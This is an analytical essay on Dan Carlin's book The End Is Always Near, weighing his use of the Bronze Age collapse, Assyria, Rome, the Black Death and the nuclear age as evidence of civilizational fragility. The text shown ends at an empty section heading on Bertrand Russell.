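# Dan Carlin's The End Is Always Near: civilizational collapse and the risks of new technology

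## What does Carlin argue in The End Is Always Near?

*The End Is Always Near* is a popular history book by the American podcaster Dan Carlin about the collapse of civilizations and whether ours could collapse too. Collapse here means a rapid loss of a society's political order, population, trade or technical skill, though its people and culture may well survive. HarperCollins published the book in October 2019 with the American subtitle *Apocalyptic Moments, from the Bronze Age Collapse to Nuclear Near Misses*. It covers events from the eastern Mediterranean of about 1200 BCE to the hydrogen bomb, and Carlin repeatedly asks whether the things that kept happening to earlier societies will happen to us.

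Carlin is a broadcaster. He took a history degree at the University of Colorado Boulder in 1989, worked in television news in Los Angeles and then moved to Eugene, Oregon, to work in radio, according to CU Boulder's *Podcaster of the Past* (2019). His first podcast, *Common Sense*, was about politics. *Hardcore History* followed a year later and made him famous. Its episodes can run past four hours and take months of reading to prepare. He calls himself "a fan of history, not a historian" in Last Podcast on the Left's *Hardcore Historians, an Interview with Dan Carlin* (2023). He therefore relies on professional historians, and because they disagree, he often presents several of their interpretations and doesn't always pick one.

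The book grew out of a review of Carlin's past work. He told Big Think in 2019 that his editors, who were guiding him through his first book, suggested laying all of it out on a playroom floor and looking for common themes. The result surprised him because he never goes back to old episodes. In the preface he compares it to a Rorschach test, since show after show turned out to be about the end of civilization in some form.

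This origin limits what the cases can prove. Carlin chose his episodes over the years because the subjects fascinated him, and the book draws on the ones about catastrophe. Such a collection can establish that collapses happen and give some sense of living through one, but it can't show how often societies collapse or how many came through a drought or an invasion without much harm. Carlin says much the same in the preface, where he leaves the asteroid probabilities to physicists and takes on the storyteller's job of looking at the human side.

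The End Is Always Near has a preface, eight chapters and a short afterword. The first two chapters, "Do Tough Times Make for Tougher People?" and "Suffer the Children", deal with toughness and child-rearing. The next four cover the Bronze Age collapse ("The End of the World as They Knew It"), the Assyrian Empire ("Judgment at Nineveh"), Rome and its neighbors ("The Barbarian Life Cycle") and epidemic disease ("A Pandemic Prologue?"). These first six chapters are in roughly chronological order. Chapter 7, "The Quick and the Dead", covers nuclear weapons, and chapter 8, "The Road to Hell", goes back to the bombing of cities that led up to them.

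### The fork

Carlin argues, roughly, that people in the past rarely expected their own world to end, but their worlds ended anyway, and we have no guarantee that ours won't. He never sets out this reasoning in steps.

Carlin's claim about what past people expected is the weakest part of his argument. In the preface, he bases it on a guess that the Egyptian whose mummy archaeologists are now digging up probably found that prospect as hard to imagine as a New Yorker would today. But many past peoples did expect an ending. Scott Rank, who hosts the History Unplugged podcast, raised this with Carlin in a March 2020 interview on History on the Net, citing the Norse Ragnarok, Armageddon and Isaac Newton's attempts to date the end of the world from the Book of Revelation. Carlin replied that one could make a decent case that such fears are hard-wired, since small groups of people ten thousand years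 ago lived close to disaster all the time. Separating two kinds of expectation can rescue the claim, since waiting for God to end everything is different from picturing your own street as an archaeological site. But the argument doesn't really need the claim, because if earlier societies fell, whether they saw it coming matters little for our own prospects.

The middle chapters cover the fall of past societies, though even there Carlin hedges, allowing for instance that Rome may have changed into something else more than it fell. In the preface, he concludes only that a modern version of the Bronze Age collapse *could* happen and that the leading superpower *could* implode, as Assyria did. He gives no odds, and the past cases aren't enough to estimate them, because those societies differed from ours in ways that affect the risk. Carlin himself described one such difference in On the Media's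 *Hurtling Toward Catastrophe* in January 2020, when he said that the Bronze Age trading system was a lot more brittle than ours and had less redundancy.

Carlin organizes the book around an idea he described as a fork in the road in episode 560 of The Jordan Harbinger Show. Our global civilization might continue the historical pattern and fizzle out like those before it, or it might be the first that doesn't have to.

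Carlin's most frequent example, which he also used for Big Think, is war between great powers. The most powerful states fought each other from the earliest records in Mesopotamia, through the Punic Wars and the Thirty Years' War, to the two world wars. They stopped around the time nuclear weapons appeared, and the more than seven decades since are sometimes called the Long Peace. Either the old pattern still holds and nuclear-armed states will fight another all-out war, or humans have ended great-power war for the first time in their history. Carlin finds these possibilities about equally hard to believe, and calls the first terrifying and the second fascinating. In the preface, he also asks whether the old pattern will continue for pandemics that kill a large percentage of the population and for cities, most of which have eventually become ruins.

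"It will happen again or it won't" is true of anything, so the argument's force comes from what each possibility implies. Most people reject the first as a movie plot without noticing that this commits them to the second, which is a very large claim about human nature or human institutions. This is a good way to shift the burden of proof, and it may be the best thing in the book.

This either/or has two weaknesses, though. One war would show that the old pattern still holds, but no length of peace could prove that it has ended, so readers in 2019 and 2219 could face the same question. It also leaves out the middle, where great-power wars become rarer without stopping. Carlin's own guess doesn't fit neatly into either outcome. He told Harbinger in an interview that he tends to think there will be one more full-scale war, because the fear of thermonuclear weapons has worn off a little, and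 that it will be the last, because the scars will go so deep. In the preface he only asks whether World War III is any more unlikely than eternal peace.

Carlin makes this vivid with the end of the original *Planet of the Apes* (1968), when the hero finds the Statue of Liberty sticking out of the sand and realizes that the ruined world is his own. He told On the Media that he loves the scene because everyone in the theater has the same realization at the same moment. He pairs it with the story of Xenophon, the Greek general who around 400 BCE came across the walls of enormous deserted cities, larger than any he knew at home. Xenophon asked the locals who had built them, and they named the wrong people. The cities were probably Assyrian, and some two centuries earlier they had been at the center of the greatest empire the world had yet seen. In the film, unlike in Xenophon's story, the ruins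 are those of the viewer's own civilization.

Carlin closes the preface with a warning against hubris and a saying of his father's, "Don't get cocky." He gave Rank a fuller version of the thought, which he credited to the economics columnist Robert Samuelson: the mistakes people made before the Great Depression look silly to us now, and we will make new ones that look just as silly to people later. This fits a little awkwardly with the preface's image of a hot stove, which you can either touch or hear about from people who did, because hearing about past mistakes only helps you avoid repeating them.

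### Toughness and childhood

Before discussing any collapse, Carlin spends two chapters on the kind of people who might have to live through one. He told Harbinger that he put these chapters first to establish how we might respond to the challenges later in the book. Going through a collapse, or coming close to one, would change people and presumably also how they raised their children.

Chapter 1 discusses the old idea that hard times make people tough, tough people build rich societies, and wealth then makes people soft, so they lose to somebody tougher. Ancient moralists such as Livy and Plutarch wrote history this way, and the approach remained respectable until about the middle of the twentieth century. Carlin concedes that historians had good reasons to drop it, including that nobody can measure toughness.

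Carlin tries to save part of the argument about toughness with two thought experiments. In the first, two boxers have the same height, weight, skill, conditioning and trainer, and he asks what decides the fight. In the second, the United States is at war with a copy of itself that has the same population, economy and weapons, but whose citizens are our grandparents, the people born between 1900 and 1930 who lived through the Depression and the Second World War. Carlin's idea of toughness includes the ability to inflict harm. That generation sent a thousand bombers at a time against cities and used the atomic bomb.

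Both setups hold everything else equal, so the one remaining difference has to decide the outcome. They can't show how much that difference matters in real wars, where nothing is equal. Carlin made up his ratings of the two generations for illustration (perhaps seven tough people out of ten among the grandparents, two out of ten in Generation X), and he says it would be strange to try to quantify toughness.

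The historical examples are more useful, partly because they support different conclusions. Sparta took boys from their families at seven, underfed them so that they would learn to steal, and punished them harshly when it caught them. It produced the best soldiers in Greece. In the traditional account, the Spartans then developed a taste for luxury and began to lose. Carlin notes that better training would explain Sparta's rise just as well as toughness does. He also cites Hans Delbrück, a German military historian of the early twentieth century, who thought that civilized armies needed drill and tactical organization to make up for the greater fierceness of the peoples they fought. Delbrück's example was Rome's wars against the Germanic tribes, which the Romans kept winning. If he was right, toughness was a real advantage, but better organization overcame it.

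Carlin argues that some people escape war and poverty, but everyone gets sick. Edward Gibbon, the historian of Rome's decline, was one of seven children, and the other six died in infancy. Carlin asks whether losses like that made whole societies more resilient. He counts this among the questions that feel important but that no one can prove either way, and concludes only that it would be odd to give toughness no weight at all.

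Carlin qualified the idea further in later interviews. He told Harbinger that toughness should match the times, and that the effort of raising Spartans today might be better put into something we need. He also suggested that the opposite of toughness may be empathy rather than weakness. He doubts that we could beat our grandparents in a war with the same equipment, and hopes we would have the sense to make peace with them. He told Rank about his grandmother, who could spend eight or nine hours repairing something that a shop down the street would replace for less money. Her skill was real, but its value depended on whether the shop was open. This example is more relevant to collapse than the boxers are, because people would need such skills if the shops closed.

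"Suffer the Children" extends the question to upbringing. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *The End is Always Near Quotes*, Carlin asks whether child-rearing could affect a nation's foreign policy, and he asks doubters to imagine a world in which half the adults had been abused as children. The idea is striking but very hard to test, because if harsh treatment was as common in the past as he suggests, there are few gently raised ancient states to compare with the rest. He is also reluctant to condemn earlier parents, since they were preparing children for a world alien to ours, and future experts may find our own best practices abusive. With Harbinger, he compared raising a child in Britain or Germany before the Second World War with raising one in Stalingrad after the battle, where a child would need different skills to survive. So the influence may run both ways, with disasters changing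 how parents raise children and those children growing up to run the society that faces the next disaster.

### What people can learn from the past

In Reason's 2024 *Dan Carlin on Podcasting, History, and Hero Worship*, Carlin gave his most direct answer to what people should learn from old disasters. He said we can learn from the past what can happen, including the worst cases, but not the kind of lesson most people want from it.

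Carlin's example is appeasement. People who say Munich proved that you can't appease dictators, and that nobody should therefore have appeased Saddam Hussein, are assuming that Saddam would have behaved exactly as Hitler did. But Hitler was one particular person in one set of circumstances. Carlin does think we can generalize from the past. When a government bans political parties, or removes the safeguards that keep people from being imprisoned without due process, we have a fair idea of what follows in most cases.

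A claim about what happens "in most cases" is still a kind of rule, so why does Carlin allow this one and not the one about appeasement? He answers only that variables differ, which is also true of party bans. The number of cases would be a better defense. Munich is a single episode, while many governments have dismantled legal protections, and we can look at what they did next. By that standard, the fall of the Bronze Age states can't support a rule about how complex societies fail, because it is a single, complicated event whose causes are still disputed. It can show that a whole region of connected states may collapse within a short time, which is how Carlin uses it.

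He is equally wary of George Santayana's saying that those who don't learn from history are doomed to repeat it. He thinks people take the wrong lessons because they look to history for proof of what they already believe, and he advises being suspicious of anyone who says what history teaches. He also told Harbinger that he had no historical analogy to help him make sense of social media and the internet.

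### Whether a book of questions can have a thesis

Carlin writes in the preface to *The End Is Always Near*, "I have no argument," and calls the book a collection of loosely connected vignettes. He told Harbinger that it was a book of questions without answers. He has described his podcasts the same way, and Merion West's *What It Means to Be a Historian in the 21st Century* quotes him as saying, "I ask questions." Some reviewers complained about how broad those questions are.

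The disclaimer is too modest, because Carlin does more than ask whether our cities will one day lie in ruins. He adds that we mustn't get cocky, which presupposes that we are at risk and that we underrate the risk, and he asserts both. He writes that a pandemic could easily arise. He also writes, in a passage on Goodreads, that people today share the hubris of the generation that the influenza of 1918 caught off guard, because a great epidemic feels like science fiction to them. COVID-19 arrived a few months after publication. Carlin has declined credit for foresight, telling Reason that he was one of the last on the bandwagon and that others had been warning for years.

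Carlin also writes that if a nuclear war ever brings on a new dark age, it won't be because anybody wanted that outcome. This is a contestable view of how disasters come about, since it places the danger more in situations and systems than in villains. He also suggests that studying past disasters is useful because knowing how often they have happened may make future ones easier to believe in.

In one place, Carlin makes a claim about what is likely, not only what is possible. He writes that it is never wise to bet against any of the four horsemen in the long term, given their track record. The preface contains nothing so strong. He was blunter when he told On the Media that we can dodge Ebola here and an avian flu there, but if humanity is around for another ten thousand years, "eventually something's going to hit."

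## Do the Bronze Age, Assyria, Rome and the Black Death show that civilizations are fragile?

Three of Carlin's four main historical cases ended with the fall of one or more states. The exception is the Black Death, though it killed close to half of Europe's population. Fragility is the tendency to suffer large and lasting damage from a shock, so a disaster alone doesn't make a society fragile. Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock and then recover or reorganize. All four cases contain some of both, which makes it hard to draw a single lesson from them.

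### The Late Bronze Age

In the thirteenth century BCE, Egypt, Assyria, Babylonia and the Hittite Empire (based in modern Turkey) dominated the Near East. The much smaller palace states of Mycenaean Greece lay at the western edge of their world. Much of this system collapsed within about fifty years, from roughly 1220 to 1170 BCE, according to the ancient historian Bret Devereaux (2026) in *Collections*. Nearly all the Greek palace centers fell between about 1200 and 1180, the Syrian port of Ugarit burned around 1190, and the Hittite Empire was gone by about 1170.

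Greece suffered most. People left the towns, large-scale building in stone stopped for centuries, and the Greeks lost writing. Elsewhere the damage was patchier than archaeologists used to think. Athens shows no break in settlement, the ports of Sidon and Byblos survived intact, and Egypt and Assyria shrank but survived. Devereaux still considers the collapse the closest the Mediterranean has come to a true end of civilization, and meaningfully worse than the fall of Rome in the west.

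Carlin told History on the Net that the most accurate answer to what happened at the end of the Bronze Age is that nobody knows. Specialists have ruled out some theories. In 1952 Michael Ventris showed that the palace records were in Greek, which contradicted the nineteenth-century theory that the first Greeks arrived in a "Dorian invasion" and destroyed the palaces. The Icelandic volcano Hekla erupted too late to be the cause, since even the earliest date for the eruption, 1159 BCE, is decades after the Greek palaces began to fall. Science News' *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended* lists drought, earthquakes, famine, disease and invasion as the remaining candidates. Devereaux adds internal unrest, long wars and broken trade, and his sense is that nearly everyone in the field now picks some version of "all of the above".

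"All of the above" can explain almost anything, so the more interesting question is how the causes connect. Eric Cline, an archaeologist at George Washington University, has made the best-known attempt to answer it. Michigan Public (2014) reported his argument that drought, famine and migration made a "perfect storm". The revised edition of his book, *1177 BC* (Cline, 2021), follows the chapter on that storm with one on systems collapse and complexity theory. An extract in Culture Trip's *1177 B.C* gives his starting puzzle, which comes from the archaeologist Nancy Sandars. The region had always had earthquakes, famines, droughts and floods, and people generally got through them without too much loss, so the puzzle is why they didn't this time.

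The usual answer begins with the palaces. Kings and temples owned much of the land and used its surplus to feed soldiers and officials, so a run of bad harvests left a king unable to support the people who kept him in power. He was also responsible for keeping the gods friendly, and failed rains looked like proof that he hadn't. When a palace fell, some of its warriors probably turned to raiding, other people fled, and the neighbors had to deal with both. Trade spread the damage. Bronze needs copper and tin, which almost never occur in the same place, so trouble hundreds of miles away could deprive even a ruler with decent harvests of the metal for his weapons, the luxuries that kept his nobles loyal and his taxes on trade.

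On this view, the Sea Peoples, the raiders described in Egyptian inscriptions, were partly a product of the collapse. Cline thinks they probably came from the western Mediterranean, while Devereaux thinks the evidence points to the Aegean, Anatolia and the Levant. Both see them as refugees as well as attackers.

Dependence on trade may explain less of the Bronze Age collapse than the popular version suggests. Egypt and Mesopotamia also needed tin, and their states survived. They farmed mainly by irrigation, while Greece and Anatolia depended on rain, which is the pattern one would expect if drought caused most of the damage. Trade better explains Egypt's long decline and why trouble in one place spread at all. Devereaux calls the whole sequence conjectural, the best fit for thin evidence.

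Carlin likes the theory that the Bronze Age system was rigid and had no backups, though he told History on the Net that he didn't know whether it was right. He explains well how interpretations change. Older books described letters still baking in the oven when raiders sacked the town. It now seems the tablets may just have been buried in the building, and the attackers could have been local rebels. The librarian Brady Clemens, reviewing the book for *BookMark*, highlights the question of how anyone can tell from a layer of ash whether a foreign army or a peasant uprising destroyed a town.

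Carlin's account of the aftermath is weaker. He writes that after the Bronze Age "no other society in the world existed to pick up the pieces" (quoted by Milam in *Book Review*), in contrast to an American collapse today, which he thinks the rest of the world could absorb. But several societies did pick up the pieces, and Cline wrote a second book about them, *After 1177 B.C.* (2024). In the excerpt *Resilience and Rebirth*, Cline (2024) sorts eight societies by what became of them. The Hittites and Mycenaeans collapsed almost completely. The Assyrians and Babylonians were resilient, though according to Science News they took centuries to regain their former prominence. The Cypriots and Phoenicians transformed themselves and did well. Phoenician sailors took over trade routes from ruined rivals and spread the alphabet that the Greeks later adopted, and metalworkers on Cyprus helped to start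 the region's iron industry. Egypt survived but was permanently weaker.

So one society was destroyed in the same half-century that another gained an opportunity. "The Bronze Age collapsed" is true of the network and some of its members, but misleading about Byblos.

### Assyria

Assyria survived all this, though smaller, and by the ninth century BCE it was expanding again. According to Jonathan Valk in *Assyria*, a review of Eckart Frahm's history of the empire, for more than a century no rival could withstand it. Babylonian and Median armies then besieged Nineveh, the capital, which fell in 612 BCE.

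Carlin (2007) had already used Assyria in the podcast *Judgment at Nineveh* to ask whether modern society will decline and fall, and he reused the title for the book's chapter on Assyria. Clemens takes the chapter's point to be that enormous changes can come terrifyingly fast, since enemies destroyed Assyria at the height of its power. Assyria did fall quickly, but it may have been weaker by then than it looked, since Publishers Weekly's *Assyria*, another review of Frahm, mentions drought and political turmoil alongside the siege.

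Carlin also points out how quickly people forgot Assyria, citing Xenophon's description of its deserted cities. In his own account, on the classics site Perseids, Xenophon calls Nineveh "Mespila". He had heard that the Persians besieged another ruined city nearby while they were taking the Medes' empire, and that its people left only after a cloud hid the sun. The local story had replaced the Assyrians with the Medes, who had helped to destroy Assyria.

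The story shows only what one passing Greek and his informants knew. The Hebrew Bible describes the Assyrian king Sennacherib's attack on Jerusalem in 701 BCE, so the Judeans hadn't forgotten Assyria. Frahm also argues that the Persian, Greek and Roman empires all drew on Assyrian bureaucracy, communications and art. The Assyrian state and its cities disappeared, but the Babylonians and then the Persians went on running a large empire by roughly the same methods.

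Babylon is a good counterexample. In a passage on Goodreads, Carlin cites the historian Gwynne Dyer's remark that Sennacherib destroyed the city as thoroughly as a nuclear bomb would have. The destruction took place in 689 BCE, and less than eighty years later Babylonian troops were besieging Nineveh.

### Rome and lost skills

The Western Roman Empire broke up over the fifth century CE, and the last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476, but the eastern half lasted another thousand years. Carlin asks whether Rome fell to the "barbarians" or passed into an equal but more decentralized era with a Germanic flair. He quotes the historian Roger Collins, who says the western empire "delegated itself out of existence" by handing territory to the people who ended up ruling it. He also cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who says that in some regions taxes were so high and services so poor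 that people welcomed the invaders as liberators.

Carlin's word "equal" is hard to reconcile with the archaeology. In *The Fall of Rome* (Oxford University Press, 2005), Bryan Ward-Perkins bases his case on pottery. Under the empire, a peasant in northern Italy might eat off tableware from near Naples, store liquids in a jar from North Africa and sleep under a tiled roof. Roman potters made huge quantities of goods to a high and fairly uniform standard, and these reached the poor as well as the rich. Ward-Perkins writes that nothing as sophisticated appears again in the west until perhaps the fourteenth century, some 800 years later. He calls the decline "the end of a civilization" and thinks the evidence rules out the fashionable view of it as a "transformation".

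Both camps may be right about different things. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), an earlier post on Devereaux's blog, notes that scholars of different topics reach wildly different conclusions about Rome, and finds some truth in each. Luke Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, a comparative history of collapse, shows how both could be right. A woman born in Roman Britain in 360 could grow up in a prosperous market town, using coins and speaking Latin. If she lived to sixty, she would see a Britain without large towns, currency or Roman officials. Over the same years, an aristocrat in southern France might notice only a change in who collected his taxes.

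The pottery shows that technical skill can go backwards for a very long time, a possibility that interests Carlin. Fine, cheap pottery needed distant buyers, safe transport and enough demand to keep specialists employed. Without those, the skill had no use, even if people still knew how to fire clay. Carlin's grandmother's skill at repairs lost its value for the opposite reason, when a shop made goods easier to buy. Greek writing was probably lost in the same way as the Roman potters' skill, because the palaces had been the ones keeping records. But a skill can decline across a region without disappearing from the world. The Greeks eventually got a simpler script from the Phoenicians, and much Roman learning survived in the eastern empire.

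Cline argues in his excerpt that some ancient civilizations did collapse, rather than merely change. He says the Hittites and the Mycenaeans suffered the complete end of their political systems and the framework around them, which the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt claimed doesn't happen to ancient civilizations. Cline adds that talking only about transformation risks whitewashing how much people suffered.

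### The Black Death and COVID-19

The plague reached Sicily in October 1347 and spread across Europe over about five years. Estimates of the death toll vary widely because nobody was counting at the time. *History's Seven Deadliest Plagues*, published by the vaccine alliance Gavi, gives 75 to 200 million deaths between 1334 and 1353, including almost half of Europe's population. *Man and Disease*, a university course text (Damen, 2022), gives more than twenty million deaths in Europe. Milam's review of Carlin puts the toll at nearly two-thirds of the continent's population.

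Carlin's own figure, in a passage from the Russian edition on Goodreads, is about 75 million, which he describes as more than half the people in the known world. This is the bottom of Gavi's range. It would be more than half only if the "known world" held fewer than 150 million people, which would cover Europe and its neighbors but not India or China. It was probably closer to a fifth of everyone alive.

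Carlin is mostly interested in how the Black Death affected people. He quotes the chronicler Agnolo the Fat on fathers abandoning children and wives abandoning husbands, and reads this as a description of an epidemic destroying social bonds. He adds that a generation later people were deeply pessimistic, and many had turned to mysticism or lived for the day. The losses were worse than those passages convey, because Christians looking for someone to blame killed their Jewish neighbors, and in some towns wiped out the whole Jewish community.

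Yet the kingdoms of Europe survived the Black Death. England and France were fighting the Hundred Years' War again within a decade. The Church lost status, according to Damen, but kept its hierarchy and its hold on religious life. Damen also traces modern labor movements to the plague. Agnolo describes families carrying their own dead to the ditch when they could find nobody to do it for money, so some family bonds evidently held.

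Kemp calls the death of a large part of the population a population collapse, or "bust". He reserves "societal collapse" for cases where government, the economy and population all crumble together, fairly quickly and for a long time. The Black Death was a bust in this sense, and if anything it is evidence against fragility, because medieval Europe's institutions survived about the worst shock on record.

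COVID-19 arrived just after the book and tested the same idea with a far weaker disease. In March 2020, Carlin told History on the Net that sensible precautions could add up to disaster if everyone stocked up and nobody went to work until the supply system broke down. He said the time to panic was when rules stopped truckers from making deliveries, because that would start to look like the Bronze Age. Supply chains did seize up in places in 2021, which Cline cites as a sign of how vulnerable we are, but they didn't collapse. Milam puts the death toll at over seven million, or about one person in a thousand. Even if the true number is several times higher, it is far below medieval levels.

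Speaking to Reason in 2024, Carlin said that the book's timing was "just a little weird" and that after earlier near misses it hadn't taken a genius to see a pandemic coming. He's right not to claim more, because although COVID-19 supported his warning that most people thought of pandemics as science fiction, we learned little from it about how modern society would handle a plague that killed a third of us.

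### What four famous disasters can prove

Carlin picked catastrophes, so his book has no chapter on the droughts and invasions that societies survived. Sandars's remark about the eastern Mediterranean suggests there were a great many of these.

The surviving evidence adds to this problem by favoring places that were destroyed or abandoned. Devereaux compares the Bronze Age collapse to a lightning bolt that lights up the night and knocks out the power. Burning an archive bakes its clay tablets hard, so a sacked palace can be far better documented than one that survived. Abandoned sites are also easier to dig than cities where people still live. Kemp adds that people who leave a city for the countryside stop leaving traces, so archaeologists can struggle to tell whether they died or moved away.

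Kemp complains that popular books on collapse rest on a few select examples, including the five in Jared Diamond's *Collapse* and the single case in Cline's *1177 B.C.* He tries to avoid this by using a database of more than 300 states across 5,000 years. The average state in his data lasted 326 years, but the largest empires, those covering more than a million square kilometers, averaged 155.

If a state's chance of ending were the same every year, an average lifespan of 326 years would mean about a one-in-four chance of ending within any given century, and for the huge empires nearly one in two. But Kemp says that most of these states did not end in societal collapse. His shortest-lived example, China's Later Han dynasty, lasted four years, and China didn't end with it. The rate of societal collapse must therefore be lower, though these averages don't show how much lower. Some of Kemp's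 cases are as bleak as anything in Carlin, such as Cahokia, a city near the Mississippi that lost half its population within fifty years and was never rebuilt.

Kemp also doubts that collapse is always bad for ordinary people. When Egypt's Old Kingdom fell, around 2100 BCE, writers lamented the end of order, but much of what horrified them was that the poor now owned beds and tombs. In Somalia, infant mortality was 24 percent lower a decade after the state fell apart in 1991, and Kemp says most measures improved even relative to the country's neighbors. That comparison leaves out the famine of 1992, and an ancient farmer who could feed himself had less to lose than a modern city dweller. Kemp's argument is still a useful correction to a book that dwells on horror, but the evidence for it is limited because nearly everyone who lived through these events is missing from the record, as Peace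 Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) points out.

Kemp still thinks that societies built on domination create the conditions for their own collapse, and in a talk reported by Stanford University (2026) he argued that democracy makes societies more durable. If so, fragility depends heavily on how a society is run, and there is probably no single answer to whether civilizations are fragile.

Carlin has a good reply to the selection objection. He never needed a rate of collapse, because the Bronze Age alone shows that such a collapse is possible. His warning about hubris requires only one further premise, that people didn't see collapse coming, and Kemp supports it. Kemp writes that, as far as we can tell, nobody living in the Bronze Age states, Han China or Rome anticipated their end, and that the Han dynasty went from a small uprising to the loss of its capital within five years. The records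 are too thin to be sure what most people thought, but if Kemp is even roughly right, feeling safe is no evidence of being safe, since people in societies about to collapse seem to have felt much the same.

That reply defends the preface, where Carlin says only that such things *could* happen, but not the title. "Always near" is a claim about how likely the end is, and four disasters spread over some 2,500 years can't support it. Cline also strongly suspects that our own society will collapse, and sooner rather than later. He then recommends backup systems for government, trade, food and banking, but admits that others would probably have suggested this without studying the Bronze Age.

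## Can humanity manage nuclear weapons, AI and whatever comes next?

The phrase "always near" describes nuclear weapons better than droughts or invasions. The Bronze Age states took about fifty years to collapse, but one human error with today's arsenals could kill millions of people in an afternoon, as Milam points out. Carlin ends the book with two chapters on how people came to build such weapons and use them on cities.

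### How bombing cities became normal

In 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt asked the countries at war to spare civilians as far as they could. American policy matched the request. Between the wars, the Army Air Corps had developed daylight "precision" bombing, aimed at particular factories or installations. Yet by 1945 the American air force was waging an essentially indiscriminate firebombing campaign against all of urban Japan, according to *Improvised Destruction* (Ralph, 2023).

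*Ghost Metropolis*, a history of Los Angeles, quotes the US government's survey of the bombing of Japan. The Americans made precision attacks on most of the roughly 500 targets. But 128,000 of the 160,300 tons of bombs, about four-fifths, fell on 66 cities that they attacked as whole areas. The damage averaged 43 percent per city and reached 99 percent of the built-up area in Toyama. The firebombing of Tokyo on the night of March 9–10, 1945, killed more than 100,000 people.

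Carlin wants to know how people who had objected to bombing civilians ended up doing it. In a passage on Goodreads, he says they designed a precision air force because the public wouldn't condone bombing women and children, but had largely dropped that concern by 1944. He calls this change a sign of the insanity of the times, and the bombing itself "logical insanity".

Each step had its logic. British crews flying at night couldn't hit factories, so from 1942 they aimed at whole cities. Cloud and high winds kept spoiling American precision raids over Japan, so General Curtis LeMay sent his bombers in low, at night, with incendiaries. The people making these decisions compared the next step with what they were already doing, and seldom with what they had done in 1939. By August 1945, the atomic bomb could seem like a way to do with one plane what had taken about 300 over Tokyo. American planners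 didn't assume it would end the war. They expected to have a third bomb before the end of August and probably to use several more before an invasion.

None of this made the outcome inevitable. Ralph thinks historians have neglected the relationship between LeMay and his chief, General Henry "Hap" Arnold, and some recent scholarship dismisses it as irrelevant to the firebombing. If the relationship did matter, different generals might have stopped the bombing sooner.

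Carlin leans further toward inevitability on Hiroshima. He thinks President Truman almost certainly had fewer options than people now imagine. He quotes the historian Garry Wills, who argued that if the public had learned of an unused knockout weapon, families would have been furious and there would have been a cry to impeach the president. That is a good explanation of why nobody stopped, but Truman could still have chosen to hold back, despite the severe political damage. Some of the scientists who worked on the bomb had proposed demonstrating it on an uninhabited place first. The day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another without his approval.

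Then the slide stopped. The United States had the only atomic bombs in the world for four years, and some Americans argued for striking the Soviet Union before it could build its own. Even Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later campaigned for disarmament, spoke in favor of threatening the Soviets with war to make them accept international control of the weapons. Truman didn't do it. In 1949, according to the transcript excerpts in Podcast Mentions' *Show 59 Blitz The Destroyer Of Worlds* (2017), one admiral after another told Congress that an atomic attack on Soviet cities would be futile and immoral. (The navy was also fighting the air force for money at the time.)

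The Korean War is Carlin's best example of restraint. In a passage from the Russian edition on Goodreads, he writes that all the major powers needed a way to deny that they were fighting World War III. When a reporter asked Truman whether it was a police action, he said it was. Carlin thinks the label mattered because a country could use nuclear weapons in a war but not in a police action.

Moral limits wore away in less than six years of total war, and leaders later restored one of them. But the United States wasn't fighting for its survival in Korea. A country that thought its survival was at stake might reason more like the planners of 1945.

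### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Thirteen days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them. The crisis is the most famous near miss, an event that could have led to catastrophe but didn't.

Carlin gives President Kennedy most of the credit for avoiding nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. In a 2020 interview with the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman, he said the odds had been overwhelmingly in favor of nuclear war. He said Kennedy by himself probably made decisions that saved a hundred million lives or more, because everyone around him wanted to act differently. "Everyone" is too strong, since Defense Secretary Robert McNamara preferred a blockade to an air strike. Kennedy also thought war was less likely than Carlin does. According to his adviser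 Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance that the Soviets would go to war at between one in three and even.

Most accounts of the Cuban Missile Crisis make Kennedy the hero, according to Bunk's *The Book That Stopped an Outbreak of Nuclear War*. They often credit him with learning caution from *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how Europe went to war in 1914. The Harvard historian Serhii Plokhy is more critical of him. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes his view that Kennedy and Khrushchev "marched from one mistake to another", misreading each other's aims through hubris, poor intelligence and cultural misunderstanding. Recent overviews tend to treat the crisis as both a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*.

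Carlin and Plokhy can both be right, because a leader may blunder into a crisis and then handle it well. Luck is harder to fit into Carlin's account. On October 27, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. The same day, American ships harassed a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy's good judgment would have been little use if the submarine's captain had fired it.

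Carlin seems to be of two minds about giving one person so much power. Milam says that Carlin points out in the book that the American Founders could never have envisioned it. But Carlin told Fridman he found it reassuring, because he trusts individuals and thinks people in groups behave like a herd. Both reactions make sense, because the outcome depends on who that person is. Carlin asked Reason's readers to imagine Richard Nixon handling the crisis. If Nixon would have gone to war, tens of millions of people owe their lives to the election of 1960, which Kennedy won by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

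### The next weapon

Carlin's six-hour podcast episode "The Destroyer of Worlds," from January 2017, covers the early nuclear age. He told Reason that its underlying question was whether humans can learn to live with weapons that keep getting more powerful. Even if we design safeguards that work for the weapons we have now, they may not work for the next one somebody invents.

People have been inventing terrifying weapons for a long time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Book excerpt* (2022) covers examples from Greek flamethrowers and Chinese crossbows to German guided missiles. It also cites the scholar H. Bruce Franklin on the American hope, already common in the nineteenth century, that a superweapon would end all war. But our survival of weapons like the crossbow is weak evidence about the future, because they could not destroy a country in a day.

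The hydrogen bomb is a better test. In April 1950 Truman received NSC-68, a policy paper that warned of a threat to civilization. Carlin notes that it also recommended continuing to develop the hydrogen bomb. In 1952, seven years after Hiroshima, the Americans tested one that was several hundred times as powerful as the bomb dropped there. Humanity has lived with that weapon for more than seventy years, so the answer to Carlin's question has been yes in at least one case.

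In the episode, Carlin describes a debate about whether people can evolve fast enough to deal with their weapons. He places Russell among those who think the game itself is too dangerous because it depends on brinkmanship, in which each side risks war to make the other back down. Three days after Hiroshima, Russell was already working on his first article about the bomb (Russell, 1945, in *The Atomic Bomb*), which calls for "new political thinking".

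### Russell's tightrope

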